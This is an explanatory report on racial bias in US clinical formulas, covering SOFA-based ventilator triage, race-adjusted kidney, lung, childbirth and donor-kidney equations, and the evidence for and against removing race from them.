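The emergency fund's revenue formula relied on a faulty proxy, and a similar pattern appears in a permanent programme. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, both make disproportionate share payments to hospitals that treat many poor patients. *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments* compares the 588 counties with the largest shares of Black residents with 1,766 others. The first group received more per resident ($9 from Medicare, against $4 for the others). But at equal levels of Medicare payment, the first group had 75.8 more premature deaths per 100,000 residents, and the share of residents without insurance was 2.5 percentage points higher.

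### Ventilators and the SOFA score

Crisis standards of care are plans for deciding who gets intensive care when there isn't enough for everyone. US plans give priority to the patients most likely to survive, instead of the usual first-come, first-served approach. During the pandemic, most plans estimated the chance of survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score that European intensive care doctors created in 1994.

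SOFA adds up six measures of organ function: blood pressure, oxygen in the blood, creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys clear), bilirubin (which the liver clears), platelet count and level of consciousness. Each scores from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 24. A high total means severe organ failure and, under a crisis plan, low priority for a ventilator.

The plans assume that the score is calibrated across groups, meaning that patients with the same score have the same chance of surviving. Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably allocating resources during crises*, tested this on Black and White patients admitted to hospital with sepsis or acute respiratory failure before the pandemic. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In the top priority group, with scores below 6, a smaller share of the Black patients died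 than of the White patients. When the researchers moved Black patients with scores of 6 to 8 into higher priority groups, their death rates were similar to those of White patients.

Ashana summarised the consequence in Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores Could Divert Scarce Critical Care Resources*. In what she called a rudimentary simulation, the miscalibration wrongly kept 81% of the Black patients in the lower priority groups out of the top group. Those patients made up 9% of all Black patients, because only about 11% were in the lower groups.

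Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, found the same bias in a separate set of records, open to any researcher, that covered 111,885 admissions to intensive care at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They tested three widely copied sets of cut-offs. To count the patients who would lose out, they raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, the increase needed to equalize the death rates of Black and White patients who qualified for care, after adjusting for differences between hospitals.

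| Plan | Scores with top priority | Deaths in top group, Black patients | Deaths in top group, White patients | Share of Black admissions wrongly excluded in a severe shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0 to 5 | 2.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% |
| New York | 0 to 7 | 4.0% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Maryland | 0 to 8 | 4.6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |

In a severe shortage, only the top group gets care. In a mild one, where only the lowest group goes without, the Pennsylvania cut-offs would have wrongly excluded 2.3% of Black admissions, more than half of all the Black admissions excluded. In the third of Pennsylvania's four groups, however, a slightly higher share of Black than White patients died (26.2% against 23.8%), though that difference could be due to chance.

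The median score was 4 for both races, and about two-thirds of each race qualified for Pennsylvania's top group, so looking only at who falls into each group would have missed the problem. This may explain why *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) found no significant association between race and priority score among 1,127 patients at two hospitals. Miller and colleagues point out that the 2021 study did not compare survival within each priority group.

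Part of the error may come from creatinine, which tends to be higher in Black patients than in White patients whose kidneys work equally well. Black patients had 9% lower odds of dying than White patients with equal kidney points. In *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity*, Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt (2023) review proposals to drop creatinine from the score or replace it with another blood marker, cystatin C. Neither change seems likely to remove the whole bias. Black patients had higher odds of dying than White patients with equal platelet points, which partly offsets the kidney error. Miller and colleagues could not establish a cause.

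### When the sickest patients come last

A crisis plan can disadvantage Black patients even if its score predicts equally well for everyone, so correcting the score would not be enough. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, studied 498 patients at six Boston-area hospitals that had scored patients in spring 2020 in case ventilators ran out. The Massachusetts plan at first combined SOFA with points for other serious illness, then, after public criticism, replaced those with points for short life expectancy.

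The combined score predicted deaths about as well for Black patients as for White patients. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as higher risk 76% of the time among Black patients and 78% among White patients. Yet 15.2% of Black patients fell into the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients. Black patients arrived sicker, and 72% of them had COVID-19, compared with 32% of White patients. The rule gives the sickest patients the lowest priority, regardless of what made them sick.

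The study is small, and the 15.2% represents 12 of 79 people. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared Black patients with White patients alone. The study is better evidence that accurate scores can produce unequal priority than of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Riviello and colleagues also simulated a lottery, which some ethicists had proposed as a fairer rule. With 140 too few ventilators for 244 patients, the score led to 76 extra deaths and the lottery to 88. With 30 too few, the score led to 8 and the lottery to 23. The lottery did not consistently help any racial group. In a different simulation that Mikell and colleagues describe, a lottery removed the racial gap in survival but saved the fewest lives. Giving ventilators to the youngest first saved the most, though that rule disadvantages older patients of every race. Black patients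 also survived more often under the youngest-first rule than under the lottery, probably because those with severe COVID-19 were younger.

Reserve systems are a less drastic option. A hospital sets aside some ventilators for groups such as people from poor neighbourhoods, and ranks patients by expected survival within each pool. Whether this is right depends on how far a hospital should compensate during an emergency for the inequality that made some patients sicker, which better data can't settle. Correcting a miscalibrated score is easier to defend, because it serves the plan's aim of saving the most lives.

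These harms are mostly hypothetical. Massachusetts never had to ration ventilators by its score, and Ashana wrote in 2021 that no hospital had yet needed to use its crisis plan. Mikell and colleagues reported in 2023 that there was still no federal standard, which left each state to choose its own method. It is unclear how many states would still use SOFA.

The score is still widely used to describe how ill patients are. In October 2025, *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* introduced its first update in 30 years, using data from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, a 2026 test on an open database of hospital records, found similar accuracy and calibration across the recorded racial and ethnic groups. The new score performed much worse for the 14.3% of patients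 whose race or ethnicity was unknown. Their death rate was 14.1%, nearly double the overall rate, and SOFA-2 underestimated it.

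## Race as a term in kidney, lung and childbirth formulas

The SOFA score does not account for the higher average creatinine of Black patients. Researchers who wrote formulas for kidney function tried to correct for this difference by adding a race adjustment, a term that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. By 2020, formulas in many branches of American medicine had race adjustments.

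### The list of 2020

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) lists 13 race-adjusted tools from eight specialties and describes the list as partial. One is the 2018 version of UTICalc, which estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in small children. Four of the others show how race terms work.

| Tool | What it estimates | Race term | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure score, American Heart Association | Death in hospital | 3 extra points for patients who are not Black | Less specialist care for Black patients |
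| Heart surgery calculator, Society of Thoracic Surgeons | Death and complications after surgery | For a low-risk bypass patient, risk of death of 0.492% if White, 0.586% if Black | Fewer operations for Black patients |
| FRAX, US version | Broken bones over ten years | Women's risk × 0.43 if Black, 0.50 if Asian, 0.53 if Hispanic | Later treatment for osteoporosis |
| STONE | Stones in the ureter, in patients with flank pain | 3 of 13 points for not being Black | Fewer tests for Black patients |

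The two heart tools adjust for race in opposite directions, but both could deprive Black patients of care. One lowers their estimated risk, which could keep them from being referred to a cardiologist, and the other raises it, which could keep them from getting an operation. Some race terms could instead lead to more treatment for Black patients. According to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a common calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk gave Black patients higher scores than otherwise similar patients, so doctors may have prescribed them more statins. Vyas and colleagues inferred the possible harms in the table from how doctors use each tool and did not measure effects on patients.

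Race usually got into these formulas because developers ran a regression on patients' records and kept the characteristics that were statistically significant predictors of the outcome. Race often was, because Black and White Americans often have different health outcomes. But a coefficient for race measures whatever difference remains after the formula accounts for its other inputs, so it can include the effect of anything the developers left out, from income to the quality of the local hospital. The surgeons behind the heart surgery calculator acknowledged that "we do not know the underlying mechanism" and included race anyway.

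Vyas and colleagues want developers to check whether the evidence for a race term is robust, whether it has a plausible cause, and whether using it would reduce inequality or increase it. Their criticisms cover three separate faults, which need different repairs:

- The racial difference may never have been real. A pattern in the developers' data may not appear in anyone else's.
- The difference may be real but have a social cause, such as worse care. The formula then treats the result of unequal treatment as a trait of the patient.
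- The difference may be real on average, whatever its cause, and still be wrong for the individual patient.

The STONE score for kidney stones is the clearest example of a race term based on a difference that was not real. Its developers gave no reason why Black patients should have fewer stones, yet the score gave as many points for not being Black as for blood in the urine. When other researchers tested the score on new patients, race did not predict stones. Removing such a term does not reduce accuracy, but the race term in kidney function formulas is a much harder case.

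### The 2009 kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in millilitres, scaled to a standard body size. Doctors use it to diagnose chronic kidney disease, choose drug doses and decide who can join the waiting list for a transplant. Measuring it directly is cumbersome because staff must give the patient a substance and track how fast the kidneys remove it. Laboratories therefore estimate GFR from a blood test for creatinine, which comes mostly from muscle. A higher creatinine level probably means that the kidneys are filtering less.

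In 2009 a research group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), published this equation, which guidelines later recommended:

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Here eGFR is the estimated GFR and Scr is creatinine in mg/dl. For women κ is 0.7 and α is −0.329, and for men κ is 0.9 and α is −0.411. The min and max terms give the curve a different slope at low creatinine. When creatinine is above κ, the min term equals 1 and has no effect.

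The last factor raises the estimate by 15.9% for any patient recorded as Black. An older equation, from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study, raised it by 21%.

To build the 2009 equation, the group pooled ten studies that had measured GFR directly in 8,254 people, 31.5% of whom were Black. It ran a linear regression to predict the logarithm of GFR from creatinine, age, sex and race. Adding a constant to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so a coefficient of about 0.148 for Black race became a factor of e^0.148, or 1.159. The equation had only two racial categories, Black and everyone else.

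The race factor is above 1 because Black participants had higher average creatinine than other participants with the same measured GFR. Without a correction, the equation would underestimate their kidney function. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle on average and so produce more creatinine. The developers treated age, sex and race as stand-ins for muscle mass, but they had incomplete data on muscle mass itself.

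Vyas and colleagues note that later analyses cast doubt on that explanation, and *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 review, calls it a conjecture. The difference in creatinine is harder to dismiss. The review *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes a study by Hsu and colleagues in which leaving race out of creatinine equations made them less accurate, even after the researchers accounted for several other influences on creatinine.

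The 2009 data were not ideal for isolating the effect of race. About 17% of the non-Black participants were candidates to donate a kidney, and so presumably healthy, compared with under 3% of the Black participants. Diabetes was much more common among the non-Black participants (37% against 11%). The regression did not account for which study each person came from, so the 15.9% may partly reflect differences between studies. Research has also suggested a smaller factor for African Europeans than for African Americans, which would be odd if the factor described a fixed biological trait.

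The group's 2012 equation based only on cystatin C, a different blood marker, had no race term and was almost equally accurate for Black patients and others. This suggests that the race term in the creatinine equations was correcting for something about creatinine rather than kidneys.

### One patient, three results

Take a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dl. His creatinine is four times κ, so the min term drops out, and the 2009 equation gives

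141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^50 = 141 × 0.1871 × 0.7038 = 18.6.

If his record lists him as Black, the laboratory multiplies by 1.159 and reports 21.5.

In the United States, patients can join the kidney transplant list once their eGFR falls to 20. With the race multiplier, a 50-year-old Black man reached 20 at a creatinine of 3.83 mg/dL, while any other man of that age reached it at 3.39. So a White man with a result between the two could join the list, but a Black man of the same age could not. If the Black man's eGFR without the multiplier fell by a hypothetical 3 points a year, the multiplier would have delayed his eligibility by about 11 months.

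Vyas and colleagues ask what a doctor should do for a patient with a White mother and a Black father, a case the guidelines did not cover. For the man in the example, the choice between 18.6 and 21.5 would depend on which race box someone had ticked. Health records also often list the wrong race, so some Black patients got the lower estimate by accident and some White patients got the higher one.

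### The 2021 equation without race

After criticism of the multiplier, some hospitals simply stopped using it. That gives Black patients the result the equation was designed to give everyone else, 18.6 in the example. CKD-EPI took a different approach. It went back to the 2009 data and ran the regression again with race left out, which changed all the other numbers:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

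The value of α is now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men, and κ is the same as before. For the man in the example the result is

142 × 4^−1.200 × 0.9938^50 = 142 × 0.1895 × 0.7327 = 19.7,

whatever his race, so he can join the list. Every man of 50 now reaches 20 at a creatinine of 3.56. That is earlier than before for Black men and later for everyone else. A White man with a creatinine of 3.5 would have qualified under the 2009 equation, with 19.2, but the new one puts him at 20.4.

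The refitted equation's result of 19.7 lies between the two old results, about two-fifths of the way from 18.6 to 21.5. This is because a regression that cannot distinguish two groups fits a curve between them, closer to the larger group. Black participants made up just under a third of the data.

The group tested the equations on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from 12 studies. The table shows the median error against measured GFR, in the same units.

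| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 creatinine, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2012 cystatin C | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier leaves a gap of 7.6 points between the groups, and so does refitting the equation, which only divides the error more evenly. Varying the share of Black participants in the data from 0 to 100% changed both groups' errors but not the gap between them. Balanced data cannot close the gap while creatinine is the only marker, because the same creatinine level goes with different average GFRs in the two groups. Adding cystatin C reduces the gap to 3 points, since the equation then depends less on creatinine.

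These errors are medians across all levels of kidney function, and the average participant had a GFR of about 76. They do not show which of the three estimates is most accurate for a man with a GFR near 20.

The race multiplier corrected the average fairly well, but it was a poor guide to any one person's creatinine because individuals vary so much. Even with the multiplier, about 15% of Black participants had an estimate more than 30% away from their measured GFR, an error about twice the size of the race adjustment or more.

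In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force to reconsider race in these equations. After ten months it recommended that every US laboratory switch to the 2021 creatinine equation immediately, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. NIDDK, the US government's kidney research institute, acknowledges in *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* that the switch may widen the gap in accuracy between Black patients and others, and that the equation with cystatin C does better. Under a policy that the *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* dates to January 5, 2023, the transplant network also modified waiting times to make up for delays that the multiplier had caused.

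### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Its software compares each result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, because these affect lung size. In the United States, the software also reduced the expected value by 10 to 15% for people recorded as Black and by 4 to 6% for people recorded as Asian.

Suppose a White patient's expected value is 4.0 litres and the patient blows out 3.0, or 75%. A Black patient of the same age, sex and height has an expected value of 3.4 litres after a 15% reduction, so the same 3.0 litres counts as 88%. If the doctor investigates anyone below 80%, only the White patient gets more tests. KFF adds that an adjusted result can make it harder for a Black patient to claim disability benefits.

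KFF traces the adjustment to a spirometer that Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery doctor, created in the 1800s. That history doesn't disprove the average difference. Expected values come from people whom researchers judged healthy, but poverty or polluted air in childhood can limit lung growth. If some of the Black volunteers had smaller lungs for that reason, the adjustment would treat the damage as normal.

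In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of expected values for everyone. The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research network, had calculated them from its existing data, weighted so that each racial and ethnic group counted equally. The single set is also a compromise, so expected values went up for Black patients and down for White ones. The lung tests seem to have changed more slowly than the kidney equation. In *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, the US Veterans Health Administration describes how it removed the kidney multiplier, but for lung tests it discusses only steps towards fairer measurement.

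### Vaginal birth after a caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another one or try for a vaginal birth. If the attempt succeeds, she recovers faster and has fewer surgical complications, but some attempts end in another caesarean. A 2007 calculator estimated the chance of success from the woman's age, body mass index, earlier vaginal births, the reason for the first caesarean, and whether she was African American or Hispanic.

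The calculator used logistic regression, with coefficients of −0.671 for African American women and −0.680 for Hispanic women. A coefficient of −0.671 multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.671, or about 0.51. For a woman with a 70% chance, the odds fall from 2.33 to about 1.19, which corresponds to a 54% chance. Being Black therefore lowered this woman's estimate by 16 percentage points. On the log-odds scale the calculator used, the reduction was nearly as large as the increase for an earlier vaginal birth.

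Vyas and colleagues ask whether a woman from the Dominican Republic who identifies as both Black and Hispanic should get both reductions. Her estimated chance would fall from 70% to 38% with no change in her body or pregnancy.

The calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean is the best example of a racial difference that probably has a social cause. The study behind it found that marital status and type of insurance also predicted success, but the developers left both out and kept race. Marital status and insurance are unlikely to affect childbirth directly, so they probably stand in for money, support or the quality of care, and race could easily do the same.

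The calculator's estimates may also reflect doctors' decisions, because an attempted vaginal birth counts as a success only if the doctor does not decide to operate during labour. If doctors were quicker to operate on Black women, the calculator would give later Black patients a lower chance of success partly for that reason. A low estimate might then discourage a doctor from offering the attempt. Vyas and colleagues point out that this could add to the higher rate of caesareans among women who are not White. The study does not show how much doctors' decisions contributed to the lower estimates, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

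*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network, the research group behind the calculator, removed race and ethnicity from its inputs in 2021. The new version's inputs include treatment for chronic high blood pressure.

### The quality of a donated kidney

The Kidney Donor Risk Index estimates how likely a kidney from a dead donor is to fail after transplant. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the US transplant system, converts it to a percentile from 0 to 100, where higher numbers mean a riskier kidney. The network has used this percentile since 2014 to match kidneys with patients.

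The developers fitted the index to transplants from 1995 to 2005. In their data, kidneys from Black donors failed at about 1.2 times the rate of otherwise similar kidneys. They did not explain the difference, but they included race as a term in the index and gave it more weight than high blood pressure or diabetes.

*Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* (Poff, 2024), a briefing for the network's board, compares two donors who differ only in race. The Black donor's kidney scores 13 points worse, which moves it into the riskiest band, from 86 to 100. Between March 2021 and March 2023, hospitals did not transplant 71.2% of the kidneys recovered in that band, compared with 26% of all recovered kidneys. Black patients are more likely than others to receive kidneys from Black donors, so the race term may also have reduced the supply of kidneys available to them.

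Unlike the race term in STONE, this difference persisted when Miller, Poff and colleagues (2025), in *Updating the kidney donor risk index*, refitted the original model to 50,769 transplants from 2018 to 2021. The coefficient for Black donors was 0.15, close to the original 0.18. The coefficient for donors with hepatitis C fell from 0.24 to −0.04 because new drugs had made the infection curable.

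The researchers still recommended a version without race. They argued that the average experience of a racial group cannot represent that of an individual donor, and removing race and hepatitis C barely affected the accuracy of the index. The index was not very accurate even before the change. Given two transplanted kidneys, it identified the one that would fail sooner about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

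Variants of the APOL1 gene may explain the average difference. Poff cites evidence that these variants, present in 13% of African Americans, lead to worse results after transplant. If they explained the whole gap, kidneys from the 13% of Black donors who had them would need to fail at roughly 2.5 times the usual rate to raise the group average to 1.2 times that rate (0.13 × 2.54 + 0.87 × 1 = 1.20). The race term would then have overstated the risk of 87% of Black donors' kidneys and seriously understated the risk of the rest.

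Vyas and colleagues consider it very unlikely that genes explain racial differences in outcomes, partly because most genetic variation lies within racial groups. That pattern holds for the genome as a whole, but variants of a single gene, such as APOL1, can still be more common in one group and affect one disease. Even then, a test for the gene is a better input than race. The US National Institutes of Health's APOLLO study began enrolling participants in 2019 to find out whether APOL1 could replace race in the index.

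On October 31, 2024, without waiting for the result, the network removed race and hepatitis C from the index and adjusted the weights of the remaining factors, as the US Health Resources and Services Administration announced in *Race and Hepatitis C Status No Longer Included in Calculation*. Because the score is a percentile, improving the scores of some donors' kidneys worsens the scores of others. Poff describes an earlier refit without race that reduced the share of Black donors in the riskiest band from 31% to 18%, close to the 16% for other donors, and moved an almost equal number of other donors into that band.

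## What happens when race is taken out of a formula

Taking race out of a formula changes a patient's result even though their body hasn't changed. This matters most when the new result moves the patient across a threshold, such as the kidney function of 20 at which people can join the US transplant list. Crossing a threshold can help people or exclude them. A worse lung result, for example, can entitle someone to disability payments but also disqualify them from firefighting.

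### Kidney transplants

The old race multiplier delayed Black patients' entry to the transplant list. Because patients gain priority as they wait, the delay also put them at a disadvantage once they were listed. From January 2023 the national transplant network therefore required hospitals to review their lists and backdate the waiting times of Black candidates affected by the multiplier, according to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

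Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues measured the policy's effect in a 2026 study, summarised in HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants*. By June 2025 hospitals had restored waiting time to 21,119 candidates, a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. The researchers linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Boston Medical Center, where Khazanchi works, reports that the rate rose both for people who joined the list before starting dialysis and for those who joined afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes in the transplant system may explain part of the increase.

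Several reported figures are simple counts, which are weaker evidence. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) reported that 506 candidates with restored time received a kidney in the policy's first six months, but some of them would have received one anyway. In Philadelphia, twelve health systems dropped race from four tools. *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, a summary from the American Organization for Nursing Leadership (AONL), reports that 721 patients there moved onto or up the transplant list and 63 of them received a kidney in 2023. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) attributes the 63 transplants to the change, but there is no comparison group to show how many would have happened without it.

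Because donated kidneys are scarce, more transplants for Black candidates could mean fewer for others. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, says in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the gain did not reduce transplants for people of other races. The study covered 56,344 Black candidates and 124,970 others (HCPLive, 2026). If every extra kidney would otherwise have gone to the second group, that group would have had only about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings. A loss that small is hard to detect, so the result is reassuring but doesn't prove that nobody waited longer.

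The gain has since levelled off. Garimella thinks this is because the policy made up for past harm, and because people with little money still have trouble getting onto the list.

Missing records also limited the remedy. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for restored time. Only 109 received it. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records the policy required, and the remaining 61 had already had a transplant, left the list or died. Patients who got no time back were more likely to have recent dialysis blood tests as their evidence. The policy may therefore have done least for people whose kidney disease was diagnosed late.

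Removing the race adjustment from the kidney function formula would make 3.3 million more Black Americans eligible for a diagnosis of stage 3 kidney disease, 300,000 more eligible for referral to a kidney specialist, and 31,000 more eligible for a transplant evaluation, according to a 2021 estimate cited in the NYC Health Department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025). The refitted equation laboratories now use lowers Black patients' results by less than removing the adjustment would, so its effect is probably smaller.

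### Lung diagnoses, jobs and disability payments

In 2024 researchers estimated how many people could be affected by replacing race-based expected values for lung tests with a single race-free set. They interpreted breathing tests from 369,077 people in US and British data sets using both the old and new values, and counted how many people changed category. They scaled up results from a representative US survey to get the national figures.

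| Outcome after the switch | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Lung function too low for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe impairment rating, used for compensation | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
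| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

These are projections of how many people could cross a threshold. Most of the 754,000 Black adults in the firefighting row will never apply to be firefighters, and doctors do not diagnose lung disease from a breathing test alone. The payments are more concrete. About 216,000 Black veterans stand to gain, most of them roughly $2,000 or $4,100 a year, while about 150,000 White veterans could lose similar sums.

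Both sides of this table could apply to the same Black worker, who would have a stronger claim for compensation but a weaker claim to a job. Race-free values can also affect treatment. Bonner and colleagues found in 2023 that surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from a Black patient when they interpreted the breathing test with race-free values. That could spare some patients a dangerous operation but deny others a cure.

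It is unclear how many of the new findings in Black patients reflect real disease. In the 2024 comparison, the two sets of values predicted symptoms, hospital stays, new disease and death about equally well. At the usual cut-off, the race-free values generally flagged more of the Black patients who had or developed these problems, but also more of those who did not. For White and Hispanic patients, the reverse was true.

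*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* gives a reason to prefer the race-neutral values. Low lung function is associated with higher mortality whatever the patient's race, and the race-based values may have led doctors to miss emphysema in Black patients.

The choice of replacement matters too. *Race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* warns that judging everyone by the values for White people could label almost 40% of Black adults as impaired, risking overtreatment and exclusion from surgery and jobs. The American Thoracic Society's single set is an average across groups, so its effect is milder. Some of the harm comes from relying so heavily on cut-offs. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function* describes a team that warns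 against treating cut-offs as objective and that successfully proposed changes to the American Medical Association's impairment guide, arguing against the use of race.

### Which hospitals have changed

More and more specialties and hospitals are dropping tools that adjust for race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026). The new kidney equation spread quickly, probably because a few companies run so many of the tests. Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp, two large laboratory chains, began using it in late 2021, according to the health information magazine For The Record.

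Heart medicine made the change later. In *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (Undark, 2026), a doctor writes that PREVENT, a race-free set of equations for cardiovascular risk, was the exception before March 2026 and is now standard. The doctor considers this a win for health equity. But the older calculator's race term may have led doctors to prescribe more statins to Black patients, so some of these patients could now get them later.

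New York City gives the most detailed picture of how hospitals change. Its health department founded a coalition in 2021, and ten health systems worked on one or more of three tools. By November 2023:

- All six teams working on the kidney equation had switched.
- One of the three lung teams had switched in at least one hospital.
- None of the seven childbirth teams still used the old calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean, but only three had built the new one into their records software. The others discouraged its use or rarely used it.

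The lung teams had to buy expensive new spirometers, and two health systems waited for the American Thoracic Society to change its guidance. Progress was still slow after it did. The Digital Medicine Society reports that five of the eight institutions that had taken on lung testing were still planning the change in 2024. Providers may also not notice when a formula changes. In a survey at NewYork-Presbyterian, one of the coalition's members, 23% of providers did not know that the childbirth calculator had dropped race and ethnicity.

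According to AONL's *Race-based algorithms to guide care are difficult to change*, University of Pittsburgh researchers identified at least 40 clinical algorithms that still included race in September 2024, and nobody can enforce a standard. A new recommendation only starts the process of change at each of the more than 6,000 US hospitals. The California Health Care Foundation blames divided responsibility, since doctors, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control only part of a tool.

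### The case for keeping race in some models

The usual argument for a race term is that it makes predictions more accurate. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue more specifically, in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, that a model can use race to account for differences in how reliable its other inputs are. Their example is family history of colorectal cancer, which raises a person's own risk. If doctors are less likely to ask Black patients about it, or if the patients are less likely to know, a record with no family history is weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a White one.

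The test included 77,836 adults from the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of the cancer, compared with 8.4% of White participants, even though a slightly larger share of Black participants developed it within ten years. A reported family history multiplied the odds of the cancer by 1.74 for White participants and by 0.98, almost no change, for Black participants.

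The researchers then built two models that differed only in whether they included race. The model without race used a single multiplier for family history, 1.26, for everyone, and it underestimated Black participants' risk. The model with race used 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half that the model without race ranked at highest risk, and 74.4% of the half that the model with race ranked at highest risk. They had about 72% of the cancers, so the model with race came closer to their actual share.

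This is good evidence that leaving race out can work against Black patients, but weaker evidence that poor records are the reason. The model with race added two terms at once, an adjustment to family history and a 38% increase in the odds for Black participants with no known family history. Zink and colleagues say that this increase probably also reflects differences in screening, access to care and environment, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise from 66.1% to 74.4% came from correcting for the records. Adding race also did little to improve how the model ranked individuals. Given one participant who developed cancer and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the one who did 61.3% of the time, up from 60.6%.

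In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) used records of 4,230 patients who had surgery in a Southern California health system to predict whose cancer would return within three years. A model without race underestimated the risk of recurrence for high-risk Black patients, and adding race largely corrected this.

The researchers also counted errors at a cut-off of 5%, above which a patient would get intensive follow-up. They chose a low cut-off because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. A 5% cut-off implies 19 times as much harm, because at a risk of 5% there are 19 patients without a recurrence for each one with it. The net benefit in the table is therefore the number of recurrences the model catches minus one-nineteenth of the number of false alarms, as a percentage of a perfect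 score.

| Group | Recurrences missed, without race → with race | False alarms among patients without a recurrence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

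Khor and colleagues conclude that including race improved fairness on several measures. It narrowed the gaps in calibration and missed recurrences, but widened the gap in false alarms between the best-served and worst-served groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. The benefit to Black patients is doubtful. About 76 of the 554 Black patients had a recurrence, so the fall in missed recurrences from 8.3% to 7.0% represents roughly one person, while about 47 more Black patients would have had unnecessary follow-up. Even if a missed recurrence is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, the added harm outweighs the benefit, which is why the net benefit fell. The balance was better for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, with about five fewer missed recurrences and 75 more false alarms.

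### Replies from those who would remove it

Critics of race terms answer that a model should use the factors that race stands in for. Digital Medicine Society staff advise hospitals to use only the most relevant, evidence-based factors, not broad racial categories. Khor and colleagues acknowledge that this has worked in some cases. The kidney equation that uses cystatin C and the revised urinary infection calculator both replaced race with other measurements.

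The New York coalition makes a more basic objection, that race is a social category and that putting it in a formula teaches doctors to see the effects of racism as biology. It also points out that one in seven babies born in the United States is of mixed race, which two-way categories ignore. The argument about biology is strong against the old kidney multiplier, with its conjecture about muscle mass. It is weaker against the race term used by Zink and colleagues, which describes the quality of a record and doesn't assume a biological difference. But a doctor who sees only a higher score for Black patients might attribute it to biology.

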